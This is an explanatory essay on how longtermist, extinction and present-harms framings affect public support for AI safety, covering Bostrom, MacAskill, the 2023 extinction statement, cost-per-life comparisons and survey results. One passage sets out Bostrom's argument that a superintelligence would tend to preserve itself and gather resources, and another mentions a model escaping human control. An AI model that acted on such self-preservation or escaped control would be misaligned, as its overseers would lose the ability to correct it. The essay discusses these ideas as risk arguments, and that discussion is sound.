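# How the framing of existential risk affects public views of AI safety and the movement's credibility

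## What framing is, and how AI safety came to be presented as a matter of human survival

AI safety is the effort to prevent artificial intelligence from doing harm. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) uses the term for technical controls, company procedures and government standards, and keeps "AI alignment" for the narrower technical problem of making very capable systems pursue goals that people can accept. The AI safety movement consists of the researchers, funders, advocates and campaigners who work to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. Many of them think AI could cause human extinction.

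People who believe that have to decide how to tell everyone else. Some have talked about the trillions of people who might live in the far future. Others talk about the death of everyone alive today, or start from harms that are already in the news. These are different ways of framing the issue. Framing means choosing which aspect of an issue to stress, and in what words, so that an audience sees it in a particular way. The choice can affect what the public thinks about AI and about the people giving the warning.

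### Same fact, or different facts

Scholars use the word "frame" loosely. Druckman (2001), in *Implications of Framing Effects*, found it in so many fields, from jury research to foreign policy, that it usually had no consistent definition. Brugman (2025), in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, explains a useful distinction between equivalence frames, which put the same fact in different words, and emphasis frames, which pick out different aspects of an issue.

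For an AI example of equivalence, suppose a researcher puts the chance that AI causes human extinction this century at 10 percent. She can tell an audience that there is a 10 percent chance AI kills everyone, or a 90 percent chance it doesn't. She can also change the time scale. A steady risk of 1 percent a year is equivalent to a risk of about 9.6 percent over a decade (1 − 0.99¹⁰), but the ten-year figure sounds much worse. Although the risk is the same under either description, Brugman points out that listeners may still learn something about the speaker's views from the choice. Someone who leads with the 10 percent, for example, is probably worried.

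Two senators who back the same bill on testing AI models can frame it differently by emphasizing different risks. One might give a speech about extinction, while the other talks about chatbots that encourage teenagers to hurt themselves. Both may be telling the truth, but their audiences hear different facts.

Most of the dispute over how to talk about AI risk is about which aspects to emphasize, and this makes framing effects hard to interpret. If a speech about extinction moves people and a speech about chatbots doesn't, the angle may be the reason, or the listeners may have learned something new. Some scholars want to stop studying emphasis frames for roughly this reason. The counterargument is that politicians and journalists routinely choose which aspect of an issue to talk about, so experiments that only compare equivalent wordings would be tidy but would miss most of what advocates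 do. Researchers have mostly accepted this argument. In a review by Brugman and a colleague, about nine in ten of the frames in political framing experiments were emphasis frames.

Advocates also compete with rival groups to define an issue, which sociologists call a "framing contest". They use "resonance" for the fit between a frame and what an audience already cares about. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) studied framing contests over AI using about 370,000 newspaper articles, 1.4 million Twitter posts and 57 interviews with AI professionals. One of the three main debates it identified was whether to slow down or speed up AI development. It also cites earlier work by Gilardi and colleagues, who proposed four narratives in AI news: existential risk, immediate societal risks, a balance of risks, and "effective accelerationism", the case for going faster.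 Their list does not include a separate narrative about duty to future generations.

### Existential risk, longtermism, effective altruism and the rationalists

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "existential risk" its standard definition. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he applied the term to any risk whose bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The term therefore covers more than extinction. A Nazi-style empire that never ended might count, even if billions of people went on living under it, whereas one that lasted ten years would not, because humanity could eventually recover. But people who hear "existential risk from AI" for the first time will probably think only of everybody dying.

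The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill made longtermism famous. His book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) defines it as the moral view that making the long-term future go better is "a key moral priority of our time". The definition contains no forecast about AI or anything else.

Effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to help others, was a large early source of AI safety's money and staff. MacAskill helped build the movement, and he described his path to longtermism in the Publishers Weekly interview *Future People Count* (2022). He began by giving more than a tenth of his income to global health charities. He founded Giving What We Can, which encourages others to donate, and co-founded 80,000 Hours, which advises students on careers. He became convinced only over time that improving the lives of future generations was one of the best ways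 to do good.

In *What We Owe the Future by William MacAskill* (2022), the Earthbound Report blogger writes that they had learned a lot from effective altruism and used its ideas in work and in giving, but that its interest in existential risk and extreme long-term thinking was among their biggest reservations about the movement.

The rationalist community is the network around the internet forum LessWrong, where many arguments about human extinction from AI first took shape. Its best-known figure, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Bostrom was already citing him in 2014.

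These camps are distinct, though they are easy to conflate because one person can belong to all of them. A longtermist may worry more about engineered viruses than about AI, and an effective altruist may spend all their spare money on malaria nets. Anyone can fear dying, whatever they think about people who will live a million years from now.

### One policy, three appeals

A law could make companies pass an independent safety test before they release their most powerful AI models. An advocate could ask for the same law in any of these ways.

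- **Longtermist framing** presents AI safety as important chiefly because of the people who could live in the far future. "Trillions of people may come after us if we don't throw their future away, so AI companies should have to pass an independent safety test."
- **Extinction framing** presents AI as something that could kill everyone, including the listener. "Advanced AI could kill every person alive, you and your children too, so AI companies should have to pass an independent safety test."
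- **Present-harms framing** presents AI risk through effects people already see or expect soon. "Chatbots are already hurting children and helping swindlers rob the old, so AI companies should have to pass an independent safety test."

The longtermist appeal and the extinction appeal can describe the same disaster and differ only in whom they count as its victims. Listeners have to accept a startling prediction to be persuaded by either, but the longtermist appeal also depends on a moral view about people who don't exist yet. In an essay for a general readership, MacAskill tries to make that view feel natural by asking readers to imagine living all the future lives themselves, and to say how careful they would then want us to be with technologies that could destroy that future.

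The present-harms appeal requires no such prediction, but it may win support for a somewhat different law. Testing whether a chatbot is safe for a lonely fourteen-year-old is different from testing whether a model could escape human control, and a legislator who has heard only about the fourteen-year-old may write a law that requires only the first test.

### From a list of disasters to "everyone dies"

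AI had a modest place in the early literature. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom listed ways intelligent life could suddenly end, roughly in order of how probable he thought they were. "Badly programmed superintelligence" came fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody shuts down. A superintelligence is a system that vastly exceeds human intelligence in virtually every area. In Bostrom's example, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

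A year later, Bostrom (2003) estimated in *Astronomical Waste* how many potential lives are lost by delaying space settlement. He supposed that each of the roughly 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, could support 10¹⁰ people. The region could then hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay in settling it would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. Bostrom argued that this is a reason to prioritize safety over speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would lose at most about 1 percent of what is available, while extinction would lose everything. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The paper's title has since come to refer more to this second kind of loss. According to the EA Forum's wiki entry *Astronomical waste*, writers who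 use the phrase typically mean the loss from failing to expand into space at all.

The same paper also estimated the loss for people who care only about those already alive or sure to be born. Sudden extinction would take an average of perhaps 40 years of life from each of the six billion or so people living at the time, a loss Bostrom put in the same range as world poverty and disease. The appeal to future people and the appeal to the living were thus both in print by 2003, though the figures for the living looked small beside 10²³.

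AI had been fourth on a list, but Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) was entirely about it. The Oxford Martin School's summary of the book (2014) says that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that our fate could come to depend on a machine in the same way. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) laid out the reasoning behind this concern, which Bostrom covered in a chapter called "Is the default outcome doom?" Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and almost any final goal gives a system reasons to preserve itself and gather resources. Together, these claims suggest that a superintelligence would be catastrophic unless its designers chose its goals with great care.

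The book's early readers were researchers and people in technology. Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended it, and Musk gave $10 million for research on keeping AI safe. Brundage complained of opinion pieces that claimed to refute Musk and Gates by listing what current AI couldn't do, when the book's point was that the problem is hard enough to need work decades in advance.

MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* was published in August 2022 and became a bestseller. It returned the focus to the far future, this time for general readers. Its subtitle refers to a "million-year view", and Plant (2023) stressed in a review that MacAskill did mean the very long term.

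The next change came in the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. In March, an open letter signed by Musk and others called for a six-month pause in developing the next generation of AI systems. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, criticized it for lacking technical nuance about where a pause was needed. On May 30, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..."

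The Center for AI Safety deliberately kept its *Statement on AI Risk* short. According to the page that hosts it, the statement was meant to make the most severe risks easier to discuss and to create common knowledge, so that experts who privately worried would know how many others did too. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Fortune that longer statements can lose their core message and that people "might object to small details" (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*). Courthouse News also reported him saying that a single sentence could unite scientists who disagreed about which risks were most likely and what to do about them. The LessWrong announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed hope that the statement would bring the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of ideas that respectable debate allows.

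The warning succeeded in attracting signatures. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories, including top executives of leading AI companies. Altman signed, as did the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. McKibben told Meyer that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier, but still hoped it might deal with one of these problems in time.

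The sentence does not mention future generations. It uses "extinction", a word everyone knows, where Bostrom had used "existential", and it compares AI to two dangers that threaten people alive today. It also asks for no particular policy. Meyer suspected that much of its appeal to company leaders was that it made their technology sound powerful without committing them to anything. He also objected that it left out existing harms such as propaganda and bias. Hendrycks had tried to address that concern in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), where he named misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks that the world had to deal with at the same time. But the press release was longer than the 22-word statement, which is what people remember.

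The wording became stronger again in September 2025, when Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They added that this was not hyperbole. Both had been among the 2023 signatories, who warned of a risk, but they were now predicting an outcome. They said they hoped to rally "regular people" as well as decision-makers.

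The choice of framing was partly about style, but it also reflected different beliefs about the risk. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes two camps within AI safety. Most people in the field, himself included, see perhaps a 5, 15 or 30 percent chance of catastrophe and want gradual measures. MIRI's leaders seem to put the chance around 95 to 99 percent and want a ban on research that makes AI more capable. Each camp says what it believes, and each also thinks its own message is better publicity. The moderates think caution preserves their access to government and industry. MIRI thinks the public is tired of careful phrasing and might respond to a plain warning. People who talk as MIRI does are often called "doomers", a mostly pejorative label for those who think AI is likely to cause human extinction.

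### What it means for a message to work

Both camps are predicting how the public will respond, and either could be right about one kind of success and wrong about another. Advocates often say that a message "works" without saying what it achieves. Surveys need a separate question for each of at least six outcomes.

| Outcome | A question that would measure it |
|---|---|
| Belief that the risk is real | How likely is it that AI will cause human extinction? |
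| Worry | How much does this trouble you? |
| Salience: how high an issue ranks among the things a person thinks important | What are the most important problems facing the country? |
| Support for policy | Do you favor a law requiring safety tests for powerful AI? |
| Willingness to act | Would you sign, donate, protest or change your vote over this? |
| Trust in the speaker | Is this person competent and honest? |

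Mobilization is campaigners' term for getting people to act. A speaker has credibility when people trust them to be both competent and honest.

Belief and salience are probably the pair that people confuse most. Media researchers use the term agenda-setting for the power of news coverage to make a topic seem important, and *Notes on frames and framing effects* (2021) distinguishes it from framing and persuasion. Coverage can make a topic seem more important without changing anyone's opinion of it. A person can also accept that a supervolcano might erupt but never think about it when voting.

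In an invented example, a nurse reads an article whose author says that AI will almost certainly kill everyone within fifteen years. She had thought the chance was tiny, and now she thinks it might be one in ten. She sleeps badly that night. Asked a week later about the country's biggest problems, she names rent and hospital staffing, because she deals with them every day. She already supported safety tests for AI, so the article could not win her over to them. She does nothing about the risk, because nothing she could do seems enough for a problem that size. She also decides that the author is a bit of a crank, because she thinks nobody could be that sure.

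In her case, one frame raised belief and worry, lowered trust, and did not change salience, policy support or action. If she had instead read about a chatbot that gave a patient dangerous medical advice, her view of extinction might not have changed, but she might have raised the matter with her union.

There are reasons to expect such splits in real cases too. Bostrom suspected in 2002 that human fear is badly calibrated for disasters nobody has witnessed, and that people avoid thinking about such depressing subjects. Alexander suggests a different reason in Astral Codex Ten. He thinks most people find a claim so inconvenient when it would change everything but isn't obviously true that they set it aside and wait for firmer evidence. He admits to doing this himself with claims about falling sperm counts and dying insects. On his account, a frightening argument can win considerable agreement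 and still change little about what people do.

The usual way to compare frames is a message test, a survey or group session in which people react to prepared messages. The article would have counted as a success in a test that measured only how likely the nurse thought extinction was, but as a failure in one that measured only whether she trusted its author.

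## Whether the case for AI safety needs longtermism

By early 2022, longtermism was becoming the most visible part of effective altruism. The movement had a Long-Term Future Fund and an FTX Future Fund, and MacAskill's book on the subject was due out in August. Some people in the movement thought this was a mistake, including some who worked full-time on AI risk. They thought anyone could see why AI was worth worrying about without first accepting a theory about future generations.

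### "You and everyone you know"

Scott Alexander complained in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022) that effective altruists often opened with the question of whether a person in the year 30,000 matters as much as a person alive today, rather than with the danger AI poses to people now living. He cited the researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast of a 10 percent chance by 2031, and a 50 percent chance by 2052, of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. So for anyone under about 50, he wrote, "unaligned AI might kill you and everyone you know".

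Alexander thought that how someone opens the case for AI safety decides what people argue about. People who hear about the year 30,000 will ask how anyone could know how their actions will affect it, or why those who are suffering now should have to wait. If they hear instead that they might die soon, they will ask whether that's true, which Alexander considered the question most worth arguing over.

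Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who had just joined Anthropic, had made nearly the same case two months earlier, and Alexander apologized for accidentally plagiarizing him. Nanda (2022), in *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"*, reduced the pitch to the claims that AI has at least a 1 percent chance of causing human extinction in his lifetime and that engineered disease has at least a 0.1 percent chance. His own estimate for AI was around 10 to 20 percent. These claims are already strange to newcomers, and he thought each additional claim was another chance to lose them. Nanda is also a counterexample to the idea that people do this work only for the sake of the far future, since he cares significantly more about people alive now than about distant generations and doesn't really consider himself a longtermist.

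That July, the pseudonymous AISafetyIsNotLongtermist published *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk*, which drew on Cotra's year-by-year probabilities. AISafetyIsNotLongtermist explained in the comments that the point was "kind of obvious" to anyone who accepted the forecasts, and that the aim was to make people feel it. But the author conceded that fear of dying is a poor reason to take up AI safety work, because one person's effect on the risk is minuscule. It's a better reason to want governments and companies to deal with the problem.

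Claire Zabel, who led a team at the funder Open Philanthropy that tried to bring people into longtermist work, applied the argument to recruitment in 2023. Many of her colleagues had become effective altruists, then longtermists, and only then started worrying about AI. She suspected that if they all woke up with no memories and learned how close the danger might be, they wouldn't choose moral philosophy as the best way to recruit help. She acknowledged, as evidence against her view, that she knew of relatively few people working full-time on these risks who had joined out of concern about the danger alone, though that could just reflect what recruiters had been saying to them.

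All of these arguments depend on the risk being fairly large. Holden Karnofsky, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, wrote in the Cold Takes post *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths prevented* that AI would be worth focusing on even with modest estimates of how many people it might affect, because the risk was so big and neglected. He was less convinced that people should work on very small extinction risks.

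### The price of a life

Whether a reduction in risk is too small to justify the spending depends on the cost per life saved, which is the money spent divided by the product of the risk reduction and the number of lives at stake. The figures that follow are illustrative, since nobody knows how much a given amount of spending reduces the risk.

Suppose $1 billion of AI safety work lowers the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, from 10 percent to 9.9 percent. With 8.2 billion people alive, that saves an expected 8.2 million lives (averaged over possible outcomes), at about $122 each. If a good global health charity can save a life for $5,000, the AI safety work saves about 40 times as many lives per dollar, without counting future people. The cost per life would be equal if the $1 billion lowered the risk by only about 0.0024 percentage points. If the reduction were smaller than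 that, a donor who cares only about people alive today would do more good by giving to the health charity.

Adding 10¹⁶ (ten thousand trillion) future lives lowers the break-even cut by a factor of more than a million, to about two billionths of a percentage point. Counting future people therefore changes the donor's choice only if the billion buys a cut between two billionths of a point and 0.0024 points. Above 0.0024 points, AI safety is the better choice even without counting them.

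Alexander similarly estimated that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth about 7,000 lives, and that a good charity would need $30 million to save that many. He thought anyone with $30 million could probably buy a much better chance than one in a million, so longtermists and thoughtful short-termists would rarely disagree in practice.

The forecaster Eli Lifland was suspicious that caring about future people and not caring about them at all both led to AI safety, because somebody may have started from that conclusion. Lifland (2022), in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, pointed out that Alexander's threshold of $30 million for a one-in-a-million reduction in existential risk is equivalent to $3 billion for a reduction of 0.01 percentage points. A proposed fund for reducing existential risk aimed to pay between $100 million and $1 billion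 for the same reduction. Alexander's threshold was only three times the top of that range, and the uncertainty in this field's estimates is far greater than a factor of three.

Lifland then estimated the cost of saving a life through each option, counting only present lives. For AI, he used an estimate that $100 million a year would remove one hundredth of the risk, assumed 30 years of spending, and put the total risk at 10 percent. On those figures, $3 billion would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, at $375 per life saved. He estimated $1,000 per life for preventing engineered pandemics and $4,500 for global health. His figure for animal welfare was the equivalent of $450 per human life, though that depends heavily on how much a chicken's suffering counts.

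These numbers are very rough. The paper behind the pandemic figure implied about $104,000 per life, and Lifland divided that by roughly 100 because the paper described its estimate as conservative. He therefore treated options within a factor of 10 to 100 of each other as roughly equal. On that basis, AI safety, bed nets and better conditions for chickens are all reasonable choices for someone who ignores future people.

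Some commenters thought even this was too generous to AI safety. One guessed that after donors had spent the first billion dollars, further money might do 10 to 100 times less good. In the illustration above, that would raise the cost of saving a life from $122 to between $1,220 and $12,200, a range that includes the charity's $5,000. Another noted that the estimates cover a century, during which people alive today will die of other causes, so preventing a disaster in 2090 would save few of them.

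Alexander replied that hardly anyone chooses this way. He argued that a normal person deciding between keeping everyone they love alive and giving chickens bigger cages wouldn't compare costs per life. Both he and Lifland have a point, because they had different people in mind. Lifland was thinking of someone who wants to do the most good and could give their money or career to any cause. Most people who hear a warning about AI aren't in that position. Lifland agreed that nobody needs longtermism to think society should do more about these risks.

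### Donors and governments

Governments already pay far more than $5,000 to prevent a death. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones valued a life at $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1 percent risk of dying worth $100,000 per person. In most of the scenarios he modeled, that value justified spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, with no value placed on future generations.

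The table shows how much the benchmark matters. Each row gives the smallest cut in extinction risk that would justify spending $1 billion.

| Who is choosing | Lives counted | Price to beat, per life | Smallest cut worth $1 billion (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor comparing with animal welfare | 8.2 billion | $450 | 0.027 |
| Donor comparing with global health | 8.2 billion | $5,000 | 0.0024 |
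| US government, counting only Americans | 340 million | $10 million | 0.00003 |
| Longtermist donor comparing with global health | 10¹⁶ | $5,000 | 0.000000002 |

A government that counts only its own living citizens can justify the same spending on preventing catastrophes with a risk reduction about 80 times smaller than a global health donor would need. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. They also think democracies can't use the longtermist argument, because it would justify too much spending. If 10¹⁶ future lives are valued at $5,000 each, a one-in-a-million reduction in extinction risk would be worth $50 trillion, close to half of what the world produces in a year. No electorate would vote to spend that much, and Shulman and Thornley don't think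 a government should impose such costs on the people it serves.

An advocate for a safety-testing law has little need to appeal to longtermism. Someone trying to persuade a talented student to give up medicine for AI research may need it, because the student could also do a great deal of good as a doctor or by donating to the best charities.

### The long term in "existential risk"

Longtermism and existential risk are hard to separate, though Alexander's title contrasts them. Bostrom defined existential risk by what it would do to the potential of intelligent life, which lies mostly in the far future. Alexander used the term to mean near-term extinction. The word "longtermism" causes the opposite confusion, because it makes people imagine schemes to influence events centuries from now. Longtermists, as Lifland noted, mostly care about the long-term effects of events that may be only 10 or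 20 years away.

Which disasters seem worst also depends on whether future people count. A plague that killed everyone would kill 82 million more people than one that killed 99 percent of humanity, which makes it about 1 percent worse if only the living count. If future people count too, and 10¹⁶ of them could live after the survivors of the lesser plague rebuilt, extinction is about a million times worse. A longtermist might therefore pay for bunkers that a few thousand people could survive in, while someone focused on the living would spend the money on vaccines. Nanda accepts this consequence of his view and considers the collapse of civilization bad enough whether or not anyone survives it.

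Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, raised the same issue with Sam Altman in a Twitter exchange that Lifland collected. Altman asked whether "unaligned AGI could kill all of us" wasn't a powerful enough case by itself. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly anything a human mind can. Buterin answered that it depends on what the case is for. He saw future generations as a reason to put AI ahead of pandemics, because the worst engineered pandemic might leave one person in ten thousand alive, enough for civilization to recover, whereas hostile AI would kill everyone.

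Some existential risks don't threaten anyone alive today. A permanent dictatorship that AI helped to set up in 2150 would meet Bostrom's definition, but it would come too late to affect "you and everyone you know".

### A fragile alliance

In his reply to Alexander, MacAskill doubted that the two groups agreed on what to do even then, and thought that agreement could easily break down as money came in or the evidence changed. He preferred to promote goals rather than means, because people who share a goal can change their methods together. People who cut back on meat for their health, for example, may replace beef with chicken. That's a bad result for anyone hoping to spare animals, since it takes many more chickens to provide the same amount of meat.

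MacAskill thought the same thing could happen with AI. If progress slowed and the danger receded, people who had joined out of fear for their lives would leave, and the people who had frightened them would look foolish. Or recruits might weigh the risk themselves and decide it was worth taking because a good outcome would be so wonderful for people alive today, in which case they would want AI sooner. He said this view was already common in Silicon Valley.

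A commenter replied that almost nobody accepts the case for AI risk and then works on something else because they don't care about future people. That's probably true, but it doesn't address MacAskill's worry about recruits who take AI seriously and want it to go faster. The same worry applies to *Humanity isn't remotely longtermist* (2024), which urges advocates to focus on the near term because most people barely care about what happens even 20 years out. In the comments, its author acknowledges that many people expect faster AI to improve the world for a few years and then leave humanity dead or obsolete. Someone who cares only about the next few years might well still want faster AI.

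### Faster AI for people alive today

Four years after MacAskill's reply, Bostrom (2026) worked out in detail what such a recruit might conclude. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he asked when to launch superintelligence if only the interests of existing people count, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He noted that everyone alive is already going to die, with about 170,000 deaths each day, and that superintelligence might cure aging. He compared the decision to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease and rejected the comparison with Russian roulette.

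His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. Without superintelligence, people have an average of about 40 years left. If it goes well, he supposed, everyone would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people more expected years of life whenever

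(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

This holds for any risk below about 97 percent, but that limit depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

Besides launching now or never, Bostrom modeled waiting while safety research lowers the risk. In his model, about 2.5 percent of the population dies of ordinary causes during each year of waiting. Suppose a launch today has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, and a delay would lower that to 19 percent. The chance of survival would rise from 80 to 81 percent, a relative gain of 1.25 percent, which is about the share of the population that dies in half a year. The delay is therefore worth it only if it lasts less than about six months. In 2003, when he counted future generations, Bostrom estimated that a one-point cut in risk was worth more than ten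 million years of delay.

How long to wait before launching superintelligence depends heavily on the assumptions. If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best wait in the model is about eight months from a starting risk of 20 percent, and about nine years from 50 percent. If research removes only a hundredth each year, the best choice at 50 percent is to launch immediately, because waiting achieves so little. But if people also care 3 percent less about each successive year of the future, the best wait in that last case is 29 years. All else being equal, the old and the sick should want superintelligence sooner than the young and healthy, so an appeal to survival might lead some people to want a pause and others to want a launch, depending on their age and health.

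Others had reached related conclusions. According to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, selfish people who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles on AI than would be rational for humanity. Houlden's summary and extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024), which builds on an earlier paper by Jones, found that the case for accepting high risk is weaker when pausing for safety work is an option.

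Bostrom said his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. His slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", means moving quickly toward AGI and then perhaps pausing briefly before full deployment. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström still read the paper as an argument for speeding up, a position he called abhorrent in *Full speed ahead*. Häggström, who was 58, thought the race to superintelligence might kill him before he reached 65.

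In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic said that its moral assumption had settled the answer in advance. By the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's survival on any slim chance of immortality. Bostrom also allows the risk figure to mean the expected share of people who die, so a launch that was certain to kill 96 percent of humanity and give the rest 1,400 years of life would pass his simplest test. Almost nobody would agree to such a launch. Bostrom replied to his critics that he didn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thought it might be one part of a more complicated morality and so worth working out separately.

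Few people hold the strict version of that view. *Common-sense cases where "hypothetical future people" matter* points out that governments routinely plan for kindergartners and floodplain residents who haven't been born yet. Most people seem to be somewhere in the middle, in that they want their grandchildren to have a world to live in and would be horrified if humanity ended, but don't think about 10¹⁶ people. Those feelings are a reason to be careful with AI even if hurrying might cure old age, and an advocate can appeal to them without mentioning longtermism.

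### Giving the real reason

Alexander made an exception to his advice for philosophers motivated by longtermism, who he thought should say so regardless of the effect on public relations. Lifland thought other advocates had a similar duty. He argued that if it's unclear whether present lives alone justify making AI safety a top priority, a pitch that implies they do is "intellectually dishonest to some extent". He objected most to using such a pitch on people who might work on the problem directly. He was less sure it was wrong to use it on donors, and less sure still about policymakers.

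When Lifland pressed him, Alexander said that his longtermism came down to a feeling that human extinction would be extra bad, even compared with many billions of deaths. Lifland replied that including this would make the pitch less dishonest. It would take only one more sentence, and most listeners would probably agree with it.

When Nanda says AI might kill everyone alive, he is being candid, because that is his actual reason. The same words can be evasive from a committed longtermist, for whom that might be only a small part of the reason. A commenter on Nanda's post objected that the short pitch left out much of what had convinced them that these risks were the best thing to work on. Nanda called the criticism fair, but said that most people who write introductions to effective altruism are longtermists trying to recruit for the same work anyway. Zabel had a similar worry about the older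 approach. She found it "a bit dicey" to invite people into a general movement for doing good while expecting them to end up working on AI.

Advocates can honestly choose which true reason to give first, as long as that reason supports what they are asking for. Concern for people alive today can support a law on safety tests, if Jones is even roughly right. It may not support a ban on superintelligence that lasts for generations, because the ban would also deny those people any cures superintelligence might bring. Advocates who would still want the ban are thinking about people who haven't been born, and should say so.

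Lifland suggested that advocates start with the danger and how close it may be, then add that part of the reason for prioritizing it is the long future humanity could have if it survives. He recommended comparing this with climate change, which many people already worry about for the sake of future generations.

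## How the public responds to longtermism and to the names of the cause

Alexander, Nanda and MacAskill disagreed about which pitch would win people over, but they were mostly guessing. In November 2024 the research group Rethink Priorities published three pilot surveys that tested some of the competing names and descriptions on the public. Longtermism was consistently the least popular of the ideas and movements tested, in both the United States and Britain.

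The results were less predictable than they may sound. Rethink had posted six questions about them on Manifold, a site where people bet on forecasts, and the bettors got four wrong. They correctly expected Americans to like "existential risk reduction" more than "longtermism". They expected the British to like effective giving, which means using evidence to choose charities, more than AI safety, but the British preferred AI safety.

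### Three pilot surveys

In the first survey, about 1,400 American adults rated how much they liked movements that direct resources to various causes. Each person saw either a moderate or a more controversial description of each cause, chosen at random. For AI risk, the moderate description was about making AI safe "through research and regulation", while the more controversial one was about threats from AI that "could threaten the extinction of humanity".

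People generally liked the controversial descriptions less. The drop was large for factory farming and the welfare of digital minds, but there was no clear drop for climate change or pandemics. Rethink didn't single out AI as an example of either, so the extinction wording probably made the AI description somewhat less popular, but not by a lot. Talk of human extinction doesn't always put people off, since the controversial description of pandemics mentioned "the destruction of humanity" and people liked it about as much as the moderate one. Rethink suspected that Covid had made such talk about pandemics sound less alarmist. Only the moderate AI description offered a remedy, among other differences, so the survey can't isolate the effect of the word "extinction".

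For the second survey, Rethink split about 2,100 Americans into three groups. One group rated names such as "longtermism" and "global catastrophic risk reduction" alone, another rated descriptions without the names, and the third saw both. Most names did worse on their own, mainly because more people gave neutral answers, perhaps not knowing what the names meant. People warmed to nearly all of these ideas when they read a description, but not to longtermism. They also picked longtermism most often as their least favorite and least often as their favorite.

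In the third survey, about 1,200 British adults rated several names with their descriptions on a scale from 1 ("dislike a great deal") to 7 ("like a great deal"). AI safety averaged 6.00, global catastrophic risk reduction 5.95, effective giving 5.65 and longtermism 4.75. Longtermism also came last when Rethink asked which topic people most wanted to learn about.

Rethink also reported the "probability of superiority", which is roughly the chance that a person will rate one item above another. It was 78 percent for AI safety over longtermism, 61 percent for AI safety over effective giving, and 51 percent for AI safety over global catastrophic risk reduction. Since 50 percent would mean no difference, AI safety was practically tied with global catastrophic risk reduction and only modestly ahead of effective giving. Researchers usually count a tie as half a win for each side. For example, if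 60 people in 100 rated AI safety above longtermism, 36 rated them equally and 4 preferred longtermism, the figure would be 78 percent. The measure doesn't show how much higher people rated AI safety.

The average British respondent mildly liked longtermism, rating it above the scale's midpoint of 4, but liked everything else they rated more.

### Why longtermism came last

Rethink's possible reasons for longtermism's low rating include that the word is unfamiliar and that, as an "ism," it may sound like an ideology. Either could explain a low score for the name alone, but Americans who read only the description, with no "ism" in it, also liked longtermism less than the alternatives. After reading what "effective altruism" meant, British respondents rated it about as highly as action on climate change, even though it is also an "ism."

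The result may be due to how longtermism was described. The description was close to MacAskill's definition, but added that the long-term future was "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away". The description of global catastrophic risk reduction named pandemics, nuclear war and asteroid impacts, which are much easier to picture. A fairer test would include concrete examples in the description of longtermism too.

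Or people may have understood the idea and thought it wasn't that important. *Longtermist Education Interventions Increase Concern for and Action to Protect Future Generations* (Syropoulos, Law and Young, 2024) provides some evidence for this, using a questionnaire that contained almost the same sentence as Rethink's description. In one experiment, 414 Americans who had just watched an unrelated philosophy lecture gave longtermist statements an average of 66 out of 100 for agreement. Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, the British survey's scores were 62.5 for longtermism (originally 4.75) and 83 for AI safety (originally 6.00). The countries and questions were different, so the similarity between 66 and 62.5 may be a coincidence, but both results suggest that people mildly approve of longtermism and aren't excited about it.

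### Ratings side by side

Everyone in the British survey rated every item. This design needs fewer respondents to detect differences, but it also encourages people to compare the items with each other. Outside a survey, someone might hear about longtermism on a podcast without seeing a list of alternatives. Rethink acknowledged that it would have to show different ideas to different groups to learn how many people each idea would attract on its own.

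People can answer very differently when they have to compare a cause with others. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked one group of Americans whether reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority, and 63 percent agreed. Another group ranked it among eight issues, and it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transportation and car crashes. Longtermism might likewise do better if people rated it alone, though nobody seems to have tested this.

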